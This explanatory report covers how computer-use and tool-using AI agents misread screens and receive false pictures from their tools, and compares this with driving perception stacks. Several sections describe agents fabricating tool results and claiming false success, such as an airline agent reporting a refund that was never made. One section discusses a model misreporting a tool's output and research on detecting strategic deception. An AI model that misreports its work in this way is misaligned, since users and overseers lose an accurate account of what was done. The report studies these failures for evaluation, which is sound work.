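# How computer-use and tool-using AI agents misperceive their environment, and how this compares with perception errors in self-driving cars

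## What does it mean for an agent to misperceive its environment?

A user asked UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source program in which an AI model operates a desktop computer, to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The model typed the message and clicked where the Send button appeared on the screen, but the program's own status window, which was small, transparent, and always on top, covered that spot. The window received the click, so WhatsApp never sent the greeting.

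*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a missing check. The clicking tool passed on screen coordinates, and nothing checked which window would receive the click. The study collects 335 confirmed failures of this general kind from 40 open-source applications.

An AI agent misperceives its environment when its picture of that environment doesn't match the facts and it acts on the error or reports it as true. An agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to software that carries out what the model writes. A computer-use agent works a graphical interface with clicks and keystrokes. A tool-using agent sends requests to files, databases, web services and other programs, and many products do both. Shao and colleagues counted more than 3,000 open-source computer-use applications that appeared on GitHub within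 twelve months, along with about 30 commercial products from large technology companies. The model receives only text and images, so it can be wrong about the computer much as someone giving directions over the telephone can be wrong about the street.

### The agent loop

Each turn of the agent's work has four steps. First, a tool observes the environment, for example by capturing a screenshot or listing the buttons and fields on the screen, and adds the result to the model's context window, the text and images the model processes to produce its next output. Second, the model chooses an action by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names an operation and its parameters, such as a click at a given pixel. Third, ordinary software parses the tool call and executes the operation through the operating system, the browser or a database. Fourth, a tool returns a success message, an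 error, a timeout or a new screenshot, which is added to the context window for the next turn. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches its step limit.

The model only writes text. It produces tool calls and sentences such as "I saved the file" by the same process, but only the tool calls change anything, because a program outside the model acts on them.

An agent's view of its environment can therefore differ from the environment's actual state. The environment state is what is true of the screen, files, databases and programs, such as which window has focus, whether a page has finished loading, or whether a row exists. The agent's view is what it takes to be true of them, based on observations, tool results and its own earlier text. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) expresses this distinction as a partially observable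 Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ that the agent cannot read directly. The agent holds a belief state $b_t$, forms a plan $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$ for its goal $g$, and turns the plan into an action $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives an observation $o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t)$, which it uses to revise its belief.

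An agent's action depends on its belief, but the outcome depends on the actual state, so a false belief can do damage even when the reasoning has no visible fault. Lin and colleagues give the example of a command to turn off the lights, which fails 10% of the time because of network delay or a system error. An agent that assumes the lights are off because it sent the command will be wrong one time in ten. $Z$ also depends on the belief, so what an agent reads from a screen depends partly on what it already believed.

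Most real agents don't store such a belief separately. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that current agents for graphical interfaces act directly on their history of observations and actions. So an outside observer has to infer the agent's view from what it writes and does.

### What an agent observes

Of the 40 applications Shao and colleagues sampled, 58% gave the model only screenshots, 15% gave it only a structured description of the interface, and 27% gave it both.

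A screenshot works with any program that has a window, but it leaves out much of what decides whether an action will succeed. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) gives the example of the word "Send", which is visible in a screenshot, though the image usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to an enabled button or which control will take the keyboard focus. An agent that works from screenshots must also do its own grounding, which means linking the intended target to the coordinates or element that will receive the action. In 38% of the applications that Shao and colleagues examined, the model produced coordinates directly from the image.

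An accessibility tree is a structured list of interface elements that the operating system or browser exposes to programs, originally for screen readers and other assistive technology. An entry may give an element's role (button, text field), name, value, state (enabled, selected, focused), position and supported actions. Web pages have a similar structure called the Document Object Model, or DOM, the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page. If the application fills in these descriptions, the model doesn't have to guess the same information from a screenshot. According to Liu and colleagues, real accessibility trees are often incomplete, noisy, stale or misleading, and the agent may have to rely on screenshots for a drawing canvas or a remote desktop. The trees can also contain thousands of entries, so software has to filter them before the model reads them, and the filter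 may remove an entry the model needs.

Tool results are the text, data or images that software returns after a tool call, such as rows from a database, the contents of a file or the exit code of a command. The model usually cannot inspect how the tool produced them, so they can mislead it even though they seem more reliable than a picture. For example, a truncated file can look just like a short one.

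An agent's observations can also be out of date. The model, the tools and the interface run at different speeds, so a page may change between the screenshot and the click based on it.

### The kinds of failure

Misreading a screen is closest to the everyday sense of misperception. The model receives an accurate observation but sees a button that does not exist, mistakes a greyed-out control for an active one, or misjudges where the target is. An agent can also misperceive its environment when the model correctly reads what it receives, but the surrounding software has given it false or incomplete information, such as an observation that omits a window covering the Send button.

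A fabricated tool result is output that the model writes as if a tool had returned it. The model may describe a file it never opened, or attribute a number to a calculator that did not produce it.

A silent tool error is a well-formed result that comes with no error message but is wrong, stale or incomplete. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, created such errors by letting a call succeed and altering only the returned value, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an element from a list. The environment stayed as a successful call would have left it, so only the agent's information about it was wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that had to add up revenue from a table, but a faulty tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those rows correctly but reported the result, $32,000,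 as the total "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

An agent can also assume that an action worked. It clicks Save or submits a form, then either moves on without checking the result or checks a screenshot taken before the change.

False success occurs when an agent claims a task is complete but the environment state shows that it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to a card, while the database has no record of either. Advani separates this from honest failure, in which the agent admits it could not do what the customer asked or transfers the customer to a human.

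These failures can overlap. An agent that carries on after a click like the one on the status window is assuming that the action worked, and if it then tells the user that the greeting was sent, it is also reporting a false success. Papers also define the failures differently. Kaynar and colleagues count any final answer that asserts wrong or unsupported values as fabrication, so their figures include the $32,000 total, although the agent computed it from real rows. By the definitions above, it is a silent tool error that the agent believed. Lin and colleagues' category of "execution hallucinations" includes both claims to have finished a step that never happened and calls to tools that do not exist. Jin and colleagues reserve "perception hallucination" for errors about what the screenshot shows. Two studies may use the same word but measure different things, so comparing their rates requires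 some care.

### Planning errors and knowingly false reports

An agent can perceive its environment correctly and still act wrongly. It may read a booking page correctly but cancel the wrong flight because it misunderstood the request, or take the right steps in the wrong order. Lin and colleagues call these errors reasoning hallucinations, meaning plans that look plausible but are logically flawed or lack support. A rough test is whether the agent would have done the same thing with an accurate account of the environment. If so, the plan was at fault. The answer is often unclear from transcripts. Jin and colleagues sorted the failures of interface agents into four perceptual and four reasoning types, but found that the types frequently occur together and had to write a labelling protocol to handle the overlap.

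The same paper has a stricter standard for what counts as the agent's own error. Let $\tilde{s}$ be the information available to the agent and $a^*$ the best action given that information. An action $a$ counts as hallucinated only if the agent is more likely to choose it than $a^*$, so that $\pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) > \pi(a^* \mid \tilde{s})$, and its expected return $Q$ is lower by more than a set tolerance $\delta$, so that $Q(\tilde{s}, a^*) - Q(\tilde{s}, a) > \delta$. Nobody can compute the ideal choice, so the paper uses the choices of human experts who see only what the agent sees. By this standard, the click on the hidden Send button may not be an error, because a careful person with the same screenshot might well have clicked there too. It is still a misperception, because the agent's view differed from the state of the environment. Defining misperception by this mismatch leaves open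 what was at fault, which seems right because much of the fault lies in software around the model.

Misperception differs from knowingly false reporting, in which the agent perceives its environment correctly but tells the user something false. The two are hard to distinguish from the outside, because both leave a tool result and a sentence that contradicts it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another party in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and knowingly false statements made without that aim, so applying the label requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. Smith et al. argue that such claims are difficult to establish at best, and that for current language models the question may have no settled answer.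 For example, a prompt that appears to make a model lie may have changed what the model believes.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safety report on its own model, describes a case somewhere between a mistake and a lie. Researchers gave the model a tool that returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model claimed that the tool had returned 491. The researchers suspected intent because they found patterns of internal activity that they associate with deception. However, a trace of the computation suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and that this figure outweighed the tool's when the model stated the tool's output. The deception-related patterns did become active after the model had written 491. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation in the user's place, it produced lines such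 as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model had not substituted the number deliberately, but that it afterwards recognised its report as misleading.

That is a single example from the model's own developer, and internal readings of this kind are suggestive rather than conclusive. Still, nobody could have learned as much from the transcript. *Rift* (2026), a paper on internal signs of deception, goes further, claiming that no behavioural test can distinguish a model that knows the truth and deliberately reports a falsehood from an honest one. Smith and colleagues are a little less pessimistic, since researchers can vary the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes as a deceptive aim would predict. Such experiments take effort for each behaviour. A study that scores thousands of runs by comparing the agent's claims with the environment state will count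 any knowing falsehoods along with the honest mistakes.

### The perception stack of a driving system

Automated driving systems also act on a picture of their surroundings that may be wrong. Engineers traditionally divide the work of building that picture into stages, together called the perception stack. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Detection software picks out the data that belong to each distinct object, and classification software labels the object's type, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Tracking links detections of the same object over time to estimate its speed and path. Prediction software extends that path over the next few seconds, often with different assumptions for different types of object, and planning software then decides whether to brake or steer. An error at one stage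 can cause errors in later ones. For example, a system that reclassifies an object may also discard its track, and so lose its estimate of where the object is heading. This fault was a factor in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Some newer systems merge several stages into one neural network, which makes it harder to tell where an error arose.

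## How do agents misread screens and interface elements?

Many computer-use agents rely on a single vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to read the screenshot and write the click. Like newer driving systems that merge several stages into one network, these agents have no separate detector or classifier for an engineer to inspect. An engineer can infer what the model perceived only from the text it writes along the way and where it clicks.

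### From a screenshot to a click

An image encoder first cuts the screenshot into small patches and turns them into tokens, the units a language model processes. In the desktop environment that *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used to generate tasks for agents, a full screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels took between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, depending on the model. That is one token for every 1,000 to 2,000 pixels, or a square 32 to 46 pixels on a side, which can be larger than a checkbox or toolbar icon. The pale grey that marks a button as disabled, or the thin outline around a text field with keyboard focus, can affect what the model does only if the encoding preserves it.

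The language model then processes the image tokens, the task and a record of recent steps, and writes the next action as text. Xie and colleagues' agents wrote a line of Python code, such as a command to click at a pair of pixel coordinates. Nothing ensures that these coordinates fall inside the button the model has just named.

Xie and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was good at planning and interpreting the screen, while another OpenAI model, built for computer use, was more accurate with coordinates. So when they generated their tasks, GPT-4.1 described the next action in a sentence, and the second model used that sentence and the screenshot to produce a click. Splitting the work this way helps only if choosing a target and locating it are partly separate abilities.

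A model may see controls that are absent, mistake a disabled control for an active one, overlook a visible element, or misjudge an element's type, such as taking a label for a button. It may also read the screen correctly but output coordinates that miss the target. Only the last of these is a grounding error in the strict sense.

### Elements that are absent, overlooked or mistaken

Jin and colleagues describe an agent, running on the general-purpose open model Qwen2.5-VL, that was asked to return to the previous screen on a phone. It identified a "back arrow" in the bottom-left corner and clicked there, but the screen had no such arrow. It should have used the phone's own back command, which was one of its available actions. Android phones with on-screen navigation buttons often show a back button in that corner, so the model may have filled in what is usually there, though one example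 isn't enough to establish this.

Jin and colleagues derived their categories by collecting the failures of three agents on existing datasets and grouping similar ones. The back arrow belongs to the category "element existence". Their other perceptual categories are "screenshot state" (the agent misjudges the overall condition of the screen), "element attribute" (it misjudges an element's appearance, its function or the interaction it allows) and "element relation" (it misjudges how elements relate to each other or to the whole screen). In the reasoning categories, the agent ignores an instruction for the current step, contradicts its own history, reasons illogically or makes up outside facts. In their example of an ignored instruction, the agent had to click the first slide of a presentation but tried to open the settings panel.

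An agent can also overlook information that is already on the page. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,756 tasks that involve looking up information in six business programs. In one task, in the customer-relationship program EspoCRM, the agent understood the instruction, and after its fifth interaction the page held everything it needed to finish. It kept acting, overlooked the key information again after its last action, and gave a wrong answer.

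Mo and colleagues attribute this to misperception of the page. An agent that failed to judge when to stop would leave much the same transcript, though the wrong final answer supports their reading. In another case, the agent was using the IT-service program iTOP when it mistook the type of an interface element and chose actions that did not fit the page. Missed coordinates are unlikely to have caused either failure, because EntWorld's agents pick an element by its identification number and software works out the position.

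Xie and colleagues saw related errors in desktop agents, which mistook pop-ups and advertisements for part of the program they were using and repeatedly tried to save a file they had already saved. The paper describes these errors without counting them, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

### Habits that override the screen

Models have learned about widely used software from its online manuals and tutorials. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) observed what happens when that knowledge conflicts with the interface in use. For three weeks, eight blind people who use screen readers gave a GPT-5 agent their everyday commands, 1,258 in all, in 12 desktop applications. The researchers later ran the same commands through four other models, and four human annotators judged every run. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, and the other models completed between 37.9%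 and 48.5%.

When asked to insert a comment in Word, the model went through the Review tab, as Microsoft's documentation describes, although the option was available under Home. Commands that succeeded in Word sometimes failed in OneNote because the model applied the steps it would use in Word. The annotators found this reliance on learned procedures in 102 of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful runs (17.1%). In 11.4% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent chose a common default instead of what the user requested, such as Normal or Narrow margins when the user asked for custom ones. The annotators could mark several kinds of failure in one run, so these shares may overlap.

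Learned-procedure errors made up about 8% of the four weaker models' combined failures, half of GPT-5's share. A model that knows more about Word may have more learned procedures to fall back on. The comparison isn't like for like, however, because GPT-5 worked live on the participants' own computers, while the other models started each command in a freshly opened application.

It is debatable whether this is a perceptual failure. Every model received a screenshot and a structured list of the controls, so it usually had an accurate account of the interface. By the rough test of whether the agent would have acted differently with accurate information, this is a reasoning error. Under the broader definition it is a misperception, because the agent acted on a false belief about where the program's commands were.

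The consequences were especially awkward for these users. In one run, the agent failed to find Word's margin settings and reported that no matching option existed. A sighted user could have checked the menu at a glance.

### The right element in the wrong place

Jin and colleagues give an example of a pure miss. GUI-Owl, a model specialised for operating interfaces, tried to press a "Continue listening" button but clicked on a spot that does not respond to clicks. They classify this as a perceptual error of the element-relation type, because the model failed to connect the button to its position. Other researchers would call it a grounding error and count it separately. Kodandaram and colleagues use "grounding error" even more broadly, for invented control names and types as well as misplaced coordinates, so their figure for GPT-5, 24.6% of unsuccessful runs, includes errors much like the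 back arrow.

The distinction matters because training can improve one ability while damaging the other. Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on a few thousand examples of interface use. The share of its outputs that an automated judge marked as hallucinated fell from 57.5% to 39.2%, but its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding targets on high-resolution screens of professional software, fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. UI-TARS, a model specialized for interfaces, also hallucinated less and located targets less accurately after the same training, while GUI-Owl's accuracy hardly changed. The hallucination figure includes reasoning errors as well as perceptual ones, so the contrast is only suggestive.

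The full method trained the model to write down the relevant elements before deciding on an action, and to check afterwards that the action matched its plan. A round of reinforcement learning then rewarded correct action types and accurate coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL's hallucination rate fell to 25.0% and its ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy rose to 31.3%.

Jin and colleagues measured these hallucination rates on queries chosen for being error-prone, so the rates don't show how often agents hallucinate in everyday use. The rates also depend on which model is the judge. Before training, GUI-Owl's rate was 54.5% with Gemini-3 as the judge and 39.0% with Seed-1.8. On a test set labelled by human experts, Gemini-3 was correct 81% of the time and Seed-1.8 69%.

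A missed click can also cause an agent to misread the screen later. Xie and colleagues describe agents that correctly identified a Save button or a browser tab but clicked beside it, hitting an advertisement or the wrong icon. The target window might then lose focus or disappear behind another one. The agents often repeated the same failed click, which suggests they still perceived it as landing where they intended.

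### Counting the failures

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, put numbers on the separate kinds of failure for one model, GPT-5.4-mini, working from screenshots. They sort failures into four types:

- *Cognitive failure* is a wrong decision about the task, such as misunderstanding the goal, choosing the wrong next step, stopping too early or assuming that a failed action succeeded.
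- *Visual state misunderstanding* is misreading the visible screen, for instance by taking a dialog to be open when it is closed.
- *Hidden operation blindness* is a failure to find an operation that no visible control offers directly, because it sits in a menu or needs a keyboard shortcut.
- *Grounding error* is a click or other low-level action that misses a correctly chosen target.

An automated judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assigned the labels. It inspected each run's instructions, screenshots, written reasoning, actions and final score. It could give one failure several labels but had to find evidence for each in the record. For a grounding error, the model's reasoning had to name the correct target, so the label depends on the model accurately reporting what it was aiming for. Choi and colleagues do not report comparing the labels with human judgement.

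Choi and colleagues found that the mix of failures differed across three benchmarks. Hidden operation blindness affected 67.1% of the 316 desktop tasks in OSWorld, but only 8.0% of a sample of 50 web tasks from WebForge, where grounding errors affected 70.0%. The WebForge figures are uncertain because the agent completed only one of the 50 tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute the contrast to interface design, since desktop programs put many commands in menus, while web pages usually show their controls but crowd many small targets together. On AgentNetBench, which scores single actions against recorded screenshots, visual state misunderstanding was the most common type of failure, at 45.1%.

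The researchers then tested whether visual memory would help. This kind of memory stores screenshots from past tasks and adds those that resemble the current situation to the model's context as examples. On OSWorld, the researchers compared four versions of the agent. The first had no memory, the second received full screenshots, and the third received only crops of the screen region that a past action had affected. The fourth, their own system AGMem, also used crops, but searched only for steps related to the current subtask. It also had a detector that blocked a proposed action if the agent seemed to be in an erroneous state, and supplied examples of recovery.

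| Share of OSWorld tasks (%), Choi and colleagues | No memory | Full screenshots | Crops only | AGMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed successfully | 18.3 | 20.4 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Cognitive failure | 82.6 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 67.1 |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1 | 69.6 | 68.3 | 32.3 |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1 | 78.8 | 60.3 | 52.5 |
| Grounding error | 27.5 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 22.5 |

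Full screenshots from similar tasks made the agent slightly better at recognising its situation but worse at acting on it. Choi and colleagues suggest that the screenshots gave helpful context but also filled the model's input with irrelevant detail. In their example, the agent had to apply a slide transition in LibreOffice Impress, where the transition settings open from a small icon in the right-hand sidebar. Without memory, the agent guessed at the Slide menu. With a full screenshot from a similar task, it aimed for the right icon but missed by more than 270 pixels, giving a horizontal coordinate of 1614 instead of 1888. With a crop of the sidebar, it hit the icon.

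Under the judge's instructions, each percentage is a share of all tasks, including the successful ones. Since 18.3% of tasks were completed, a share of 82.6% means that practically every failed task was labeled "cognitive failure", so the label doesn't help much in identifying what caused any one failure. (The two figures add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because some tasks earned partial credit.) Nearly nine in ten failed tasks also involved a misread screen, but the labels don't show whether the misreading caused the failure.

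Visual misunderstanding fell substantially, to 32.3%, only with the complete AGMem system. Choi and colleagues credit the narrower search, but their comparison adds it together with the error detector, so either could be responsible. The detector is a form of visual critic, a second model that checks the first one's reading of the screen. Crops alone left visual misunderstanding almost unchanged, and grounding errors stayed above the level of the agent without memory.

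### What benchmark scores measure

Grounding benchmarks come closest to isolating the last step. The model receives a screenshot and a description of a target, and it scores if it clicks on the target. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the three small models in Jin and colleagues' study scored between 22.6% and 43.8% before extra training. Larger models do far better. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* leaderboard lists 20 models with an average score of 59.2%, and the best is OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 86.3%. The page marks all 20 results as self-reported and none as verified.

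Self-reported scores are hard to compare because they depend on the test conditions. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, a guide from the developers of a model called MAI-UI, says that the major laboratories rarely disclose the image resolution, coordinate system or exact prompt behind their results. They also don't usually mention whether the model could zoom in, which matters a great deal when the target is a few pixels wide. The developers have their own product in the comparison, but readers can check this claim by looking at whether published scores come with these details.

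Even a perfect score on the benchmark would leave much of perception untested. The model is told which element to find, so it never has to decide whether a button is enabled, whether a dialog has closed, or whether the element it needs is on the screen. An agent could score very well and still look for a back arrow on a screen without one.

Desktop benchmarks require those judgements but combine them into a single result. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These figures come from OpenAI's own simulations of response time. OpenAI also describes Astra as the state of the art in computer use. Both scores are far above GPT-5.4-mini's 18.3% on the older OSWorld, but the comparison is loose because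 that benchmark is different and that model is smaller.

A score of 72.6% doesn't measure how often the agent misread the screen, because an agent can read everything correctly and fail by planning badly, or misread a screen several times and recover. An agent that hit its target 86.3% of the time and could never recover from a miss would get through ten clicks in a row only about 23% of the time, and tasks that last 40 minutes presumably need many more clicks than that. Either most targets on ordinary screens are much easier than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, or agents correct many of their misses, and probably both are true.

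Changes to planning can also change a task score while the underlying model stays the same. When Xie and colleagues added Agent S3, software that plans explicitly and checks intermediate steps, to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, success on the study's easiest tasks roughly doubled. Scores also fell sharply on longer tasks. With the same software, GPT-5.1 completed 62% of the easiest tasks but only 14% of those that chained six subtasks. The longer tasks also involved more programs and more switching between them, so the drop reflects memory and coordination as well as the extra chances to misread something.

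A more direct test of perception is to change what the agent observes while keeping the model and tasks the same. Mo and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger version of the model that clicked on the missing back arrow. It completed 10.7% of the business tasks from screenshots alone and 27.2% from the accessibility tree alone, so reading screenshots was a serious weakness for this 2025 model. Adding the screenshot to the tree lowered its success rate to 22.3%. After further training on the same kind of business software, adding the screenshot helped, and the model completed 53.7% of the tasks with both sources, compared with 35.2% with the tree alone.

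## When does the software between agent and screen supply a false picture?

SeeAct, an open-source web agent, was looking for a table column named "topics". A user would have reached the column by scrolling the table sideways, but the software gave the model only the visible part. The model concluded several times that no candidate matched, which was correct given what it had received, and then stopped.

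SeeAct is one of the 40 applications in which Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures, including the WhatsApp greeting that never went out. They kept only failures they could trace to the tools between the model and the interface, so their collection is good evidence of how tools mislead an agent, but it can't show how often the tools are at fault compared with the model.

### Collecting and confirming the failures

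Shao and colleagues started from about 500 GitHub repositories and kept 40 applications that ran a working agent loop and had enough code and bug reports to study. Sixteen operate websites, 17 desktops and 7 phones. From about 2,000 bug reports, they removed those about infrastructure, other software packages or ambiguous user instructions, then used keyword filters, a GPT-4o classifier and manual review to narrow the rest to 208 candidates.

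Half of the candidates were closed reports, where the researchers could rely on the developers' own discussions and fixes. The other half were still open, so the researchers tried to reproduce the failures by writing 62 tasks, each with a starting state and a test of success, and running each task 20 times. They confirmed 99 candidates, accepting one only when several kinds of evidence, such as tool logs and the state of the screen before and after the action, pointed to the same mistake in the tools.

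The researchers then searched the other 39 applications for each of the 99 mistakes and counted every match they could reproduce, which brought the total to 335. About 70% of the cases therefore came from this search, not from the confirmed bug reports. A mistake that many programmers make counts many times even if it rarely affects users, so the shares below describe the collection, not how often these failures occur in use. The applications are all open-source, and 63% were less than a year old. Commercial agents may have fixed some of these faults, but outsiders can't inspect their code to find out.

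| Stage of the agent loop | Failures | Share | Typical fault in the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 88 | 26.3% | Omits or distorts part of the interface |
| Planning | 104 | 31.0% | Continues without checking for progress |
| Execution | 82 | 24.5% | Rejects or alters the action, or performs it too early |
| Feedback | 61 | 18.2% | Returns success too early, or loses track of a session |

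Many of these failures have little to do with a false picture. One browser agent could insert more than 530,000 tokens of web page content into the input of a model that accepted at most 128,000. A Windows assistant crashed because the model had written "x=331 y=79" without a comma. Both faults stop the agent, so the user finds out at once.

In 119 of the 335 failures, the agent behaved wrongly and the program kept running. In roughly 170 more, the agent also behaved wrongly, but a crash or another kind of halt gave the user a reason to check. The 119 silent failures are more dangerous because the agent can base later steps on the error.

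### Omitted and distorted observations

Shao and colleagues use the term "state exposure gap" for cases where a tool leaves out interface information that affects the next action. Examples are the missing column in SeeAct and the window that covered WhatsApp's Send button. Similarly, when a dialog opens, a tool may still return a description of the page behind it. By the study's averages, only about 14 of the 335 cases are of this type, although it is the clearest example of a model reasoning well from a bad observation.

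Some tools give the model false information. Clevrr-Computer, a desktop agent, has a function that tells the model the screen size, but it returned 1920 × 1080 whatever the actual display. If the display were 2,560 pixels wide and the model relied on the reported size, it would place the middle of the screen at pixel 960, three-eighths of the way across. In a log, the resulting click looks the same as one caused by the model's poor aim, so code like this may cause some of the grounding errors that researchers attribute to models.

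Coordinates can also be wrong because units are mismatched. Liu and colleagues describe agents that confuse screenshot pixels, the scaled pixels of a high-density display and the coordinates that the operating system uses for clicks. In UI-TARS-desktop, the program that failed to send the greeting, two components rounded differently, because JavaScript rounds 2.5 up to 3 while Python rounds it to the nearest even number, 2. A one-pixel error matters only at the edge of a control, but it would not be visible in the screenshot.

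A tool can also reject a target that the model chose correctly. LaVague, another web agent, tested whether an element was clickable by checking its centre. It refused to click one element because something covered the centre, although clicking an exposed part would have worked.

AppAgent, which operates smartphones, is a more doubtful case. It assigns a number to each element it detects on the screen, and the model replies with the number to tap. On a screen with 66 elements, the model replied with 70, and the program crashed. Shao and colleagues count this as an observation failure because no code checked that element 70 existed. But the model invented the number, so the software failed to catch a misperception rather than causing one. The crash may even have been the better outcome, because an invented number below 66 would have made the phone tap an unintended element.

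### Tools that change the screen or the action

Taking a screenshot can change what is on the screen. In one task for computer_use_ootb, a desktop agent, the model had to choose an option from a dropdown menu called "Numbers Covered". When it opened the menu, the screenshot tool closed it. The next image accurately showed a closed menu, so the model opened it again, and the cycle continued indefinitely. Shao and colleagues classify this as a planning failure because the program had no check for repeated actions. Missing checks for progress account for about 80 of the 104 planning failures.

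Tools can also replace the action a model requested. AutoMate, a desktop agent, turned a request to scroll 200 pixels into a scroll of 500 pixels. A function in the Windows assistant pywinassistant expanded a short search query into irrelevant text before sending it. The model's record of its own actions is then false, even if every screenshot is accurate. A model that isn't told about the substitution may conclude that the page lacks the item it skipped, or that the search engine has nothing useful on the topic.

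### Observations that come too early

Cua, a toolkit for computer-use agents, sent a keystroke to the operating system and returned a success message before the system had redrawn the screen. The next screenshot showed the interface as it had been before the keystroke. The model therefore received a success message and an unchanged image, with nothing to indicate that the image was out of date. Pressing the key again would be a sensible response, but Shao and colleagues warn that a stale screenshot can lead an agent to repeat a transaction.

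Shao and colleagues found this kind of timing fault in eight applications, and their averages imply about 11 cases, or 3% of the collection. This may be an undercount, because they excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs due to unstable environments, and timing faults tend to be intermittent.

Most of the other feedback failures involve sessions, windows or connections that ended without the agent being able to tell. While booking a flight, Surf, an agent that works on a rented virtual desktop, tried to extend the desktop's time limit after the desktop had already shut down. In related cases, agents treated a black screen as a page that needed refreshing and kept clicking.

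How long an agent must wait to avoid taking a screenshot too early varies greatly. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, recorded the screen ten times a second while an agent worked through 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a version of the OSWorld benchmark. The screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle after an action, but the slowest 1% of actions needed at least 15.8 seconds. A fixed wait long enough for 99% of actions would leave the agent idle for more than 14 seconds after a typical one. The official scripts for running agents on OSWorld use waits of 0 to 10 seconds. Waiting until the screen stops changing can also fail, because a page may pause while it is still loading.

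With the benchmark's standard waits, 9.6% of steps by an agent running on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a large commercial model, relied on a premature screenshot, compared with 11.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model. Su and colleagues counted a screenshot as premature if the screen had changed noticeably in the half-second before it and changed again before the agent acted. An unrelated animation could meet that test, so some of these screenshots probably did no harm.

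### The delay between screenshot and click

Even a screenshot of a fully settled page can be out of date by the time the agent acts, because the model takes several seconds to decide what to do. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between each screenshot and the resulting click or keystroke. For Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 OSWorld tasks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The sample is small, but other measurements are similar. Xu cites a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for Android agents, and *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 5 to 15 seconds for a typical reasoning step on the web.

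Jiang and colleagues give an example of a page changing between an agent's screenshot and its click. The Forbes homepage appeared in its normal form, and the agent chose a spot to click to continue reading. An advertisement then loaded over part of the page, so the click landed on the advertisement and took the agent to the advertiser's page. A person would usually have seen the advertisement appear and moved the mouse, but the agent received no new image until after it had clicked.

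Jiang and colleagues describe the problem with two states of the page. Let $s_c$ be the state when the agent observes the page and $s_u$ the state when its action takes effect. $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The action goes astray when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

A change in the page is harmless as long as the action still refers to the same thing. A click at a pair of coordinates lands on whatever is there at the time, but a click on an element identified through the page's structure follows the element if it moves. If the element has disappeared, the second kind of click usually fails, which is better than hitting something else.

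The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites that changed while the agents were planning. The seven agents that clicked at coordinates failed in all 14 cases. One of them, Midscene, also received a structured description of the page but failed because it still clicked at coordinates. The three agents that acted on page elements handled pop-ups, rotating carousels and late-loading advertisements.

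However, all ten agents failed when the page's information changed but its layout did not. In one case, agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when they looked and $700 by the time they acted, and every agent bought the ticket. Following the element did not help, because the Buy button was still the right button. Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on their own pages to fall within the delay between looking and acting, so their results show that agents don't notice such changes, but not how often they happen on ordinary pages.

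### Separating delay from bad judgement

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested whether agents miss moving targets because they are bad at choosing where to click. They ran the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, the interface froze while the model was thinking. In the second, the agent received changing images, but the program accepted any response that would have been right for the first image. In the third, the interface kept changing and the response had to be right when it arrived. When Qwen3.8-27B had to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second, it succeeded in all trials under the first two conditions and in none under the third, although its clicks arrived before the deadline.

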